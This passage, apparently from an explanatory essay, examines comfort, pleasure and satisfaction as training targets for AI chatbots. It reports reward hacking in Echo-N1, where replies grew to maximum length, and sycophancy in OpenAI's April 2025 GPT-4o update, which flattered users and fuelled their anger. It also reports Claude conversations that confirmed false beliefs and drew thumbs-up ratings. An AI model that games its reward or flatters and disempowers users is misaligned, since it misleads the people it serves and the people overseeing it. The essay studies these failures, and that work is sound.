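| Conversation | Distance at start | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Sum of rewards |
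|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with reassurance | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| Opens with the hard question | 5 | 5.83 | 4 | 0 | −0.83 + 1.83 + 4 = 5 |

The hard question doesn't lower the total reward if the woman ends up with the same level of need as she would have without it. This is an advantage over scoring each reply on its own. But the total also doesn't reflect how she got there. Suppose the conversation with the hard question ends with her planning an apology, and the reassuring one ends with her convinced that her friend was entirely to blame. If the judge finds no remaining need in either case, both conversations receive a total reward of 5, which doesn't indicate whether the chatbot solved her problem or only soothed her.

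The distance formula is adapted from potential-based reward shaping, in which engineers add differences like these to an existing reward to speed up learning. These additions largely cancel out over time, so they don't change which behaviour is best. MICA has no other reward, so its only goal is to be close to the origin.

MICA also differs from the plain sum in two ways that favour quick relief. It discounts later rewards by 5% per turn, so the reassuring conversation is worth about 4.7 when valued from the start, and the other about 4.5. It also bases half of the credit for each reply on how its immediate reward compares with those of other replies, and the hard question scores poorly on that comparison whatever happens afterwards.

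The researchers had a good practical reason for these choices. They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with two comparison methods that used only the undiscounted total for each conversation. Those methods raised its EMPA score from 15.7 to 28.2 and 31.7, while MICA raised it to 58.2. Feedback on individual replies trains a model much better than a single score at the end, and a judge can score relief reply by reply.

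### Can the judge tell soothing from solving?

A defender of MICA could say that the judge, not the formula, should determine whether the user's problem was solved or the user was only soothed. Under the EMPA judge's instructions, the proactive score is supposed to track a real change in the user's ability to act, and encouragement alone should not count. If the woman feels calmer but still cannot face her friend, a careful judge would leave z above zero, and the two conversations would no longer receive the same total.

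Zhang and colleagues, who designed *EMPA*, also warn that apparent improvement may mask unresolved issues. A conversation passes their test only if the judge has recorded enough total progress towards equilibrium, so a user who calms down while the chatbot does very little does not count as a success. A conversation that meets this requirement can pass even if the user is still in distress, as long as the chatbot kept addressing the needs that mattered most. That is a sensible rule for someone with a deep trauma, which nobody could resolve in an evening.

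The researchers also replaced 98 replies with hollow ones, such as platitudes, motivational slogans and psychological jargon. The score fell in 82% of cases. A simpler scoring method that they tried for comparison gave the hollow replies higher marks on average.

These safeguards work fairly well against empty flattery, but less well against soothing that does calm the person. The effort requirement is for more movement towards equilibrium, as measured by the same judge, and it is not part of MICA's reward formula. The judge also sees only a conversation with an invented person, so there is no real friendship that could later turn out to be mended or ruined.

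A sample conversation in *MICA* suggests that the judge can score too generously. A simulated woman is thrilled because she has learned to parallel park. Over 12 replies, the trained chatbot congratulates her and restates her feelings in warmer words, but makes no practical suggestions. The judge gives 11 of the 12 replies one point of progress on all three needs, including her ability to act. She does bring up some painful memories, such as an instructor who told her that she had no feel for the car. But she arrived happy, with her problem already solved, and a model built around a set point can only record her conversation as a reduction in unmet needs.

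Huang and colleagues criticise both RLVER and MICA for using the same scoring rules throughout a conversation, even though a person's needs change as it goes on. Their system, CARE, writes new criteria for each turn and learns from human preferences how to weight them. After training, it gave the most weight to affective support early in a conversation and to cognitive support from about the eighth turn.

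They then asked 15 people with backgrounds related to psychology to choose the best of three replies without knowing which system wrote which. The annotators chose CARE 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. They chose MICA and RLVER about equally often, although MICA had beaten RLVER on the Sentient Benchmark by between 18 and 32 points, depending on the judge. The annotators were judging single replies on someone else's behalf, so their choices don't measure what was good for the user either, but they are a reason to doubt that large gains in simulated mood mean much to people. None of these tests tracked how real users fared, unlike the trials in the next section.

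Huang and colleagues also warn that a chatbot can become more persuasive as well as more supportive when its reward adapts to the user. They therefore want developers to watch for manipulation and over-reliance.

### Echo-N1: an accurate reward model that failed in training

Before MICA, the same company trained a companion chatbot called Echo-N1 and had trouble with one of its reward models. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of rewarding empathetic replies. One was a scalar reward model, which gives each reply a single number. The other wrote out its reasoning about what the user needed, then judged whether the chatbot's reply was better than a reference answer.

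The scalar model did better on test questions. It picked the more empathetic of two replies 98% of the time, compared with 93% for the other model, and led by 78% to 69% on replies from an unfamiliar source. But when the researchers used it to train the chatbot, the replies grew longer until they hit the maximum length, regardless of their content, and the reward rose with them. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system scores highly in a way its designers did not intend.

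The researchers traced the collapse to their data. The better replies in their examples were usually longer, so the scalar model had learned to rely too heavily on length. Making it compare each reply with a reference answer delayed the collapse from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000 but did not prevent it. The model that reasoned in words did not cause the same collapse.

Any comfort signal taken from a learned judge carries this risk. (A later section deals with overoptimisation in general.) Longer replies are easy to notice, and RLVER found that they did not explain its gains. A chatbot that had learned to steer people away from upsetting subjects would be much harder to notice, because the conversations would look like successful emotional support.

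### Why comfort is not happiness

If a machine measured comfort perfectly, would it also be measuring happiness? The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, came close to equating the two. He held that the greatest pleasure is freedom from bodily pain and mental distress, and that once people have it, further delights vary their pleasure without increasing it. A rival school, the Cyrenaics, objected that freedom from pain is the condition of someone asleep.

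The Cyrenaic objection applies directly to set-point models, because a machine can bring the distance to zero either by meeting a need or by removing it. The robot could give the man with the new hip enough sedatives to keep him drowsy until June, and he would have very little discomfort. It could also gradually persuade him that weddings are a lot of fuss and he would be happier watching on a screen. Once he no longer cares about walking his daughter down the aisle, he has no unmet need when he doesn't do it. A person with no projects or attachments can be very comfortable, but few people would want that life for someone they love.

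A designer could respond by adding needs to the list, such as being awake, having friends and pursuing goals. This would rule out the sedatives. But the designer would then be deciding what a good life contains and counting the lack of any of these things as discomfort, whether or not the person minds. That is an objective-list theory of wellbeing written as a distance formula, and it needs the same defence as any other objective list.

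Many good things are also uncomfortable. The man's exercises hurt, learning the violin means months of sounding terrible, and an honest conversation with a friend may ruin the evening. A defender of comfort can reply that such discomfort leads to more comfort later, and add up comfort over years instead of minutes. This works well for the exercises, which spare him a great deal of pain and frustration later. But the signal becomes sparser as the period gets longer, and comfort was attractive as a training target because its signal was dense.

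Grief is harder to explain as discomfort accepted for a later benefit. A woman whose husband has died is far from any set point, yet she might refuse a pill that would end her grief by the weekend without side effects, because she thinks grieving is part of having loved him. A hedonist can say she is mistaken, but anyone who thinks she may have a point has to accept that less discomfort is not always better for a person.

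The economist Tibor Scitovsky raised a different objection in *The Joyless Economy* (1976), a book about why prosperity had brought Americans so little joy. Drawing on psychological research into arousal (how stimulated or alert a person's nervous system is), he argued that people are comfortable when their arousal is near its optimum, but feel pleasure when it moves towards the optimum. Continuous comfort therefore removes one of the conditions for pleasure. Someone who snacks all afternoon is never uncomfortable, but doesn't enjoy dinner much because they have no hunger for it to relieve.

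Too little stimulation is also unpleasant. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid students to lie on a bed in a small room, wearing goggles and cuffs that blocked most sight and touch. The students had food and rest but nothing to do, and most quit within a few days. Scitovsky thought that people need novelty and challenge, and that Americans were buying too much comfort and too little stimulation. One reason he gave was that enjoying music or good conversation takes skill, which takes effort to learn.

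The distance reward does not capture Scitovsky's distinction. Suppose a man goes for a long walk and comes home tired and hungry, two units from his set point. Dinner and a bath bring him back to it. The rewards are −2 and +2, which sum to zero, the same total as if he had spent the afternoon on the sofa. On Scitovsky's account, he has had a pleasure that the sofa could not give him. The formula adds a reward for the relief but subtracts the same amount for the discomfort that made the relief possible.

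A defender could answer that boredom is also a discomfort and include a need for stimulation in the set point. That would explain the students at McGill, and Scitovsky would agree that stimulation has an optimum level. But on this view the walk and dinner would still be worth nothing in total. Scitovsky's argument, however, applies only to mild discomforts that people choose and can end, such as working up an appetite. It gives no reason to leave anyone in hunger that they cannot relieve.

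### When comfort is the right target

The objection that a tool for a narrow task should have a narrow target is largely right. A painkiller given after an operation only has to relieve pain, which is good on every major theory of wellbeing. So it would be unfair to criticise RLVER or MICA for failing to measure happiness.

Even pain relief needs more than a comfort score. On the night after his operation, the man with the new hip rates his pain at eight out of ten, and the nurses try to lower it. Because opioid painkillers also slow breathing, they watch how alert he is and may settle for a three rather than zero. The next day they get him out of bed, even though it hurts, because lying still raises the risk of blood clots. If the pain suddenly gets worse, they look for an infection or a dislocated joint instead of just increasing the dose. Comfort is a good target here because the staff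 supply the limits and the other goals. Without them, an automatic pump that lowered his pain score by any available means would be dangerous.

Emotional support is harder to keep narrow. A woman who wants ten minutes of sympathy after a bad day at work may need nothing else, and a searching question about her career would be unwelcome. An hour later she may ask the same chatbot whether to leave her husband, and the reply that calms her fastest could be bad advice. A nurse can use a chart and consult colleagues to tell whether sympathy is enough, but the chatbot has only the conversation. It is rewarded for finding out only if the answer affects her mood before the conversation ends.

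Repetition makes this worse. If she complains about the same job every evening for a year and feels better each time, a reward like RLVER's would record about 365 successes, even if the relief kept her from looking for another job.

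## Pleasure, and the difference between liking and wanting

A hypothetical machine could measure enjoyment directly instead of unmet needs, tracking exactly how much pleasure or pain a person felt at every moment. If hedonism is true, this machine would be measuring wellbeing itself and would only have to increase the balance of pleasure over pain. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument that this measure would still leave something out.

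### The experience machine

In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates a person's brain so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while in fact they float in a tank. He retold the story in 1989, in a version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes in full. A person who plugs in does so for life and forgets having done it, so the knowledge that nothing is real never spoils the pleasure. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to help them. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and philosophers have built this argument on the refusal:

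1. If only pleasure and pain affect how well a person's life goes, then life in the machine is better for a person than ordinary life, because it contains more pleasure.
2. Most people would refuse to plug in, even setting aside their duties to others and any fear that the machine might break.
3. The best explanation is that something besides experience, such as really having written the novel, is good for them in itself.
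4. So pleasure and pain are not the only things that affect how well a person's life goes.

The second premise is true of Nozick's own story. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the story to first-year students in New Zealand, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the story's assumptions, for example that the machine might not work as described.

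Most of the dispute is about the third premise. People often prefer to keep what they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Someone who refuses the machine may be attached to their present life rather than to reality itself.

Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had lived in an experience machine all along and could now leave. Someone who cares above all about reality should want to leave. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% would stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% would stay even if they were really a millionaire in Monaco. When De Brigard told students only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay. The groups were small (24 students answered the prison version), but these answers are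 hard to explain if people mainly care about reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that aversion to risk may also make people turn down an unfamiliar life.

Reversing the story doesn't remove status quo bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers therefore asked about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine. About 55% of students said Boris should choose the machine, compared with the 16% who would enter Nozick's machine. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) attributes 16 percentage points of the rise to removing various distractions from the story, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to dividing his past equally between machine and reality. Attachment to the status quo accounts for some of the refusals, but probably not all.

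Rowland points out that Boris's machine also offered far more pleasure. A person can think that reality is good in itself and still think that enough extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose the real life for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer, as a hedonist would, that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. People who saw no difference should also have split about evenly between the two answers.

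A better objection is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality in Rowland's version. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life, in case they are wrong. Rowland's result shows that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

Part of that weight may reflect concern for other people. In a newer survey by Weijers, 42% of 140 Americans thought they should accept a place in a machine. When he told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% thought so. In both cases, accepting meant never meeting their real family and friends again.

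A hedonist can reply that the majority is wrong about what is good for it, and no survey can refute that. But a machine meant to learn what people value can't ignore the surveys so easily. In several of these tests, roughly half the respondents would not exchange reality for more pleasure, and a machine that tracked only pleasure would plug them in along with everyone else.

### Two systems in the brain

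Pleasure is also hard to infer from behaviour, because people usually, but not always, pursue what they enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the 1990s that different brain processes produce liking, which is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, which is the drive to seek it again. A smoker who grimaces at his twentieth cigarette and lights another an hour later wants cigarettes more than he likes them.

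*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses Berridge's work to argue that machines should not learn values from choices alone. Some interventions suppress wanting without affecting liking, and others do the reverse. Wanting can also change without any new experience of pleasure. Rats normally dislike very salty water and avoid it, but after researchers deprive them of salt, they come to like it, and they start to want it even before tasting it in that state.

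Sotala proposes a different definition of human values, based on reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation is the total reward a learner expects from there on. Situations that lead to rewards therefore acquire value themselves. If a boy's grandmother always has cake for him, he will come to feel good about her street, and later perhaps about visiting family in general. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the brain stores the value of these concepts at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling of thinking about them. Some concepts, such as family, may keep their appeal after the original reward has gone, while others lose it, as the street would if the grandmother moved.

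A machine built on this idea would first work out what a particular person finds rewarding, including food, company, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible futures. For an unfamiliar future, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find living in it, and from that predict how they would come to feel about it.

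That last step could go badly wrong, because a person whose brain the machine had rewired for constant pleasure would find life extremely rewarding. Sotala's safeguard is to judge the machine's actions, as well as their results, by the person's present values. If the person would now object to the rewiring, the machine may not do it. The same test would also stop it from connecting most of the people who refuse Nozick's experience machine to such a device.

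Sotala concentrates on liking because the things people want without liking look more like compulsions than values. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and it is plausible for the smoker. It can also fit a woman who spends a year nursing her dying father and enjoys almost none of it. In Sotala's account, feelings attach to concepts, so she may feel strongly positive about being a good daughter even on days she hates. A machine that measured only her pleasure from hour to hour would miss that feeling.

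Feelings about concepts are not always a good guide either. Sotala describes how a person who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any event where someone might suggest going. By his definition, avoiding such events becomes one of the person's values. Most people with a phobia would rather a machine helped them get over it than helped them avoid these events. Sotala says the framework can represent a wish to be rid of a feeling as another feeling, but does not fully explain why people act against such wishes.

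### Human reward as the target

If learned values can go wrong in this way, a machine could instead aim at whatever those values were learned from. Patrick Butlin examines this option in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). He judges a target by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. As a rough check, he asks whether such a life would contain the usual goods of objective-list theories, and he is wary of any target that would give a high score to life in an experience machine.

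Butlin takes a person's reward function to be their innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count as rewards, and injury and illness count as negative rewards. Ice cream, books and particular friends do not count as rewards, because people have to learn to value them. In this sense, the reward function is more fundamental than any learned value.

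A life full of these rewards would do fairly well on Butlin's test, provided that high reward from company requires real relationships. It would contain plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. Knowledge and achievement seem most likely to be missing, but some psychologists and computer scientists think the brain also rewards progress in learning. If so, a highly rewarded person would keep learning and developing their abilities.

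Butlin also sees reasons for pessimism. In a computer simulation, the reward comes from outside the learner. A human brain generates its own reward signals from sensory input, so electrodes could produce the signals without the food or friends that normally cause them. The theory doesn't specify whether "reward" means the signal or its normal causes, so it is unclear whether such a life would count as highly rewarded. The relationship between pleasure and reward is also uncertain. If they are the same thing, a machine that maximised reward would have good reason to build Nozick's tank.

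Humans may not have a single reward function. The brain seems to learn values through several systems, which may respond to different rewards, and reinforcement learning may be a poor model of how people choose. These questions were still open in 2026. One proposal is that people's rewards include reaching goals they have acquired, such as seeing their children flourish, which would bring the reward function much closer to what they care about. De Font Reaulx objects that people presumably acquire such goals by learning, and that this learning already requires a target.

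### Happiness as a pleasant surprise

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define happiness differently, by how rewards compare with expectations. They were trying to define happiness for an artificial learner, not to propose a goal for machines that serve people. But they wanted their definition to fit human happiness too, and it shows what would happen if a machine used it as a target.

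They first observe that pleasure and happiness do not always go together. In one example, Alice joins a trial of a drug that gives intense pleasure but damages people's lives in the long run. One morning her injection feels wonderful, so she realizes she is not in the placebo group. She is unhappy, even though she feels more pleasure than she expected.

In their definition, the happiness of a learner at a given moment is:

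happiness = r + γV(after) − V(before)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, and V is the learner's estimate of its future rewards, taken before and after it receives the latest information. The factor γ, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less. Computer scientists call the result the temporal difference error, and many learning programs use it to correct their estimates. The brain chemical dopamine is closely linked to a similar quantity.

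In another of their examples, with invented numbers and γ set to 1 for simplicity, Mary is on a plane and expects 100 units of reward from the rest of her life. A flight attendant gives her a drink worth one unit. Then the pilot announces that the engines have failed, and her estimate drops to five. Her happiness is 1 + 5 − 100 = −94. If she had been sure from the start that the plane would crash, her estimate would already have been five, and her happiness would be 1 + 5 − 5 = 1, all of it from the drink.

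For a given outcome, lower expectations mean more happiness. Suppose two women take the same holiday, worth six units to each. The one who expected eight units scores −2, and the one who expected two scores +4. A machine designed to raise their scores could improve their holidays, but lowering their expectations might be easier.

The machine gains nothing by disappointing people, however, provided that it counts the disappointment. Suppose it tells the first woman that her hotel is dreadful. Her estimate falls from eight to two, so she scores −6. When the holiday turns out to be worth six, she scores +4. Her total is −2, the same as if the machine had said nothing. In general, the intermediate estimates cancel, as the intermediate distances do in MICA, so total happiness is what a person receives minus what they expected at the start. The machine does gain if people expected little before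 it started counting, as a child brought up to hope for nothing would.

Low expectations can also stop people from getting anything better. Daswani and Leike describe a learner that can stay where it is for no reward, or lose one unit of reward to move to a place that gives two units at every step. A slightly pessimistic learner never moves, so its reward and its happiness stay at zero. A slightly optimistic one moves, and is unhappy for one step and then happy for some time.

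As the learner comes to expect its two units, its happiness falls back to zero. Daswani and Leike prove that any learner that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. They connect this with the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after events such as marriage or a lottery win.

This is a serious problem for anyone using the definition as a target. People with reliably wonderful lives and people with reliably miserable ones would all average zero, because they are never surprised. A machine could score better by giving someone a bad life that kept turning out slightly less bad than they expected.

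The evidence that human happiness works this way is also mixed. Daswani and Leike tested their formula on data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between gambles and sure rewards and reported how happy they felt. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports, compared with 0.59 for a model that added up people's winnings. Daswani and Leike call the comparison inconclusive because the average expected reward in the game was close to zero, which made the two models' predictions similar.

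### Why people get used to good things

In *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan suggest that people habituate because it helps them learn, even if it stops them from staying happy. They simulated simple creatures looking for food on a grid. The food was worth one point and most other squares nothing. The researchers scored each creature by the food points it collected, but what it "felt" depended on three things: the points themselves, how they compared with what it expected from that move, and how they compared with a fixed level of aspiration.

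In a small world where creatures could stay at the food once they found it, those that felt only the points they earned collected about 1,320 points on average, while those that felt only the comparison with their aspirations collected about 2,100. An empty square feels like a loss to an ambitious creature, so it avoids squares that have disappointed it and tries new ones, and it finds the food sooner. Comparison with expectations helped most when food was scarce or kept moving.

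The creatures with these relative feelings found more food but were less happy, if the strength of the feeling counts as happiness, which the researchers acknowledge is an assumption. Aspirations that were too high made the creatures miserable and worse at finding food. Every empty square felt good to a creature with an aspiration slightly below zero. Such a creature would probably never find the food, and Dubey and colleagues call it "deluded".

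The deluded creature shows what can go wrong when a machine aims for good feelings. On this account, feelings evolved to steer people towards what helps them survive and reproduce, not to record how well their lives are going. If a machine lowered a man's aspirations until his dull job felt satisfying, its score would rise whether or not he could have found a better job, and his feelings alone would not show whether he could have.

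The simulations show that something like habituation can help a simple learner, not that human habituation evolved for this reason. But they make it less surprising that people can still be drawn to something that no longer pleases them.

### A month with a warmer or colder AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial to look for this pattern in people who talk to AI. They recruited 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and race. For four weeks, participants talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end.

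The researchers varied how much the model tried to form a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, and shows interest in the user as a friend might. A relationship-avoiding one is formal and impersonal. To control this, the team trained a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it ran. Adding the whole pattern gave the warmest version (+1), subtracting it gave the coldest (−1), and there were three versions in between. The team used steering instead of written instructions because users can talk a model out of instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style, the steered model hardly changed.

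The study also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones. Unless marked otherwise, the figures are points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of the warmer versions | Change during the month |
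|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after |
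| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Benefit shrank with warmer versions |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) | Measured before and after |
| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) | Measured before and after |

The warmer versions' advantage in engagingness shrank because people grew slightly bored with them and came to like the colder ones more, at about the same rate. Kirk and colleagues count engagingness and likeability as measures of liking, and sadness at the end of the week as a measure of wanting. Over the month, the warmer versions lost much of their advantage in liking, while people became more attached to them.

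Kirk and colleagues reject a comparison between this pattern and a good marriage, in which excitement fades and attachment grows, because people also felt less connected and less understood as the weeks went on.

The emotional health score combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The interval around zero was narrow, so any average effect of the warmer versions on emotional health, good or bad, was probably no larger than a twentieth of a standard deviation. People's moods were slightly better after conversations during the month, but this led to no detectable difference in their overall emotional health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

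The researchers also fitted separate trends to each participant's liking and wanting, then grouped participants by whether each trend rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the AI more while wanting it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of developing dependency.

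That figure needs care because the sorting used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one. The wanting trend rested on four weekly answers, and the average rise came mostly from the last week, when everyone was about to lose the AI. Sadness at a parting is also not quite the craving that Berridge means. The pattern was common with the colder versions too. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 who get a warmer version instead of a colder one, a difference of only about four percentage points. The figure is one in 11 when warmer versions with personal conversations are compared with colder versions with conversations about politics.

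At the end, the researchers offered participants the chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took time and earned no extra money, and about 44% did. People who had talked to the AI for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people in a separate study who had talked to it in a single session. Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random, so something other than the month of conversations could explain the difference. The same weakness affects their suggestion that people who had personal conversations were not harmed but missed a benefit they would have got from talking about politics.

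Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all highest at the moderately warm setting of +0.5 and lower for the warmest version. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth, and the typical 2025 model scored about +0.3. A developer who adjusted a model's warmth to maximise either liking or wanting would therefore end up near the same setting, and the trial found no sign that this would improve users' emotional health.

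These results give some support to Sotala's preference for liking. As the month went on, a machine that followed people's liking would have had less reason to choose the warmer versions, while one that followed their wanting would have had more. But at the end people still liked the warmer versions more, by four points, with no matching gain in health. First impressions were the most misleading, yet developers commonly train models on judgements of single conversations.

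The trial studied the general population, so its results are weak evidence about lonely or mentally ill people, who may react more strongly. It used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model far smaller than the leading systems of 2025. Steering the model towards warmth also made it more likely to agree with users, so some of the effects may come from flattery. The zero effect on emotional health is for a warmer AI compared with a colder one, not with a walk or a phone call to a friend, because nobody was randomly assigned to a month without AI. The researchers also paid participants to turn up every weekday, so the trial could not show whether those who came to want the AI more would have given up anything else to talk to it.

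## Satisfaction: ratings of an answer and ratings of a life

Satisfaction is a person's reported judgement that something is good enough. Nobody can yet record a person's pleasure moment by moment, but it is easy to ask people whether they are satisfied, and they judge by their own standards instead of a designer's. People can be satisfied with an answer, an episode or a whole life, but developers usually have ratings only of answers.

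Suppose a man storms out of his brother's wedding dinner after a quarrel. That night he asks a chatbot whether he was right to leave.

| What he rates | A typical question | When he answers | What the rating leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Thumbs up or thumbs down? | Seconds after reading it | Whether the advice was sound, and what his brother does next |
| The episode | Looking back, how bad was the quarrel? | Weeks later | Much of how it felt at the time, and how long it lasted |
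| His life | How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10? | Perhaps a year later | Which of a thousand events moved the number |

A user might click thumbs-up on an answer, later regret the quarrel it led to, and give his life the same rating throughout. A developer who trains a model on such clicks, hoping to improve the user's life, assumes that ratings of answers and ratings of lives rise and fall together.

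### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside its answers. In April 2025, when 500 million people were using it each week, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, and withdrew the update within days. The company published two accounts of what happened.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's behaviour. In the update the paper discusses, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

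The new version reached all users on Friday 25 April. It was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too geared towards pleasing people. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

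The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, more cautious account listed several changes, including the new feedback signal, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can add up in this way. A frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward, the frank answer wins by 0.90 to 0.66. A change that raises approval's share by 20 points, to 40%, leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.80 to 0.72, so testing one such change alone would not reveal a problem. Two such changes raise the share to 60%, and the flattering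 answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70.

Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from that data.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, a method called A/B testing. These users seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

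The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on these measures. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' first impressions.

The clicks still have some value. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a user can easily tell when his code won't run. It is much harder for him to judge an answer that has just called his business plan brilliant. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which might help once the business has opened. But he would still be rating the chatbot, and if the business failed, he might blame the bank instead of the chatbot's advice.

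### Thumbs-up for conversations that could do harm

The update lasted only a few days, but a larger body of data suggests the same thing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could leave people "disempowered", meaning that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Examples include a chatbot confirming that someone's neighbours are spying on them, calling a boyfriend toxic, or writing a break-up message that the user sends word for word.

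In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, which was the most common severe type. The ratings came from another sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI classifier flagged the interactions with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. For all three types, the share of thumbs-up was higher among flagged interactions than in the whole sample.

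The classifier also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user reporting what they did next. When users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, the thumbs-up share was well below average. These users often expressed regret, and some who had sent messages drafted by the AI wrote things like "it wasn't me". But when users had come to believe something false, the share was above average. Most of them still believed it, and some thanked the chatbot for helping them see it.

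One would expect this if people's ratings reflect harm only once they have noticed it. Someone may realize within an hour that sending a cruel message was a mistake, but a person who adopts a conspiracy theory may never learn that it is false, and may click thumbs-up because it feels like a discovery.

Sharma and colleagues point out that they cannot know how the same users would have rated a different reply, so the ratings do not show that people prefer disempowering answers to better ones. Perhaps people who ask for a break-up message are grateful for any competent help, and would also have liked a chatbot that first asked what they wanted to say. The ratings also apply to whole conversations and come only from users who chose to give them. Subject matter alone seems unlikely to explain why flagged conversations scored well. If they did so only because they were about relationships rather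 than, say, faulty code, the difference should disappear within each subject, but the researchers found the same pattern across subjects.

They also tested a reward model of the kind developers train on comparisons. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This barely changed how common disempowering replies were. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers therefore seems safer than raw clicks, though it did not steer the chatbot away from disempowering replies.

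Most people never click a rating button, so a developer might hope to infer their satisfaction from their next message. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the users' messages followed such a reply. The researchers scored each method by the share of the messages it flagged that did follow a dissatisfying reply, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Guessing would score about 17.8%, and the best method scored about 33%. A small model given only the chatbot's reply, and nothing the user wrote afterwards, scored 32%. People often do not express their dissatisfaction in words, or at least not in words that these methods could recognise.

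### Flattering advice compared with critical advice

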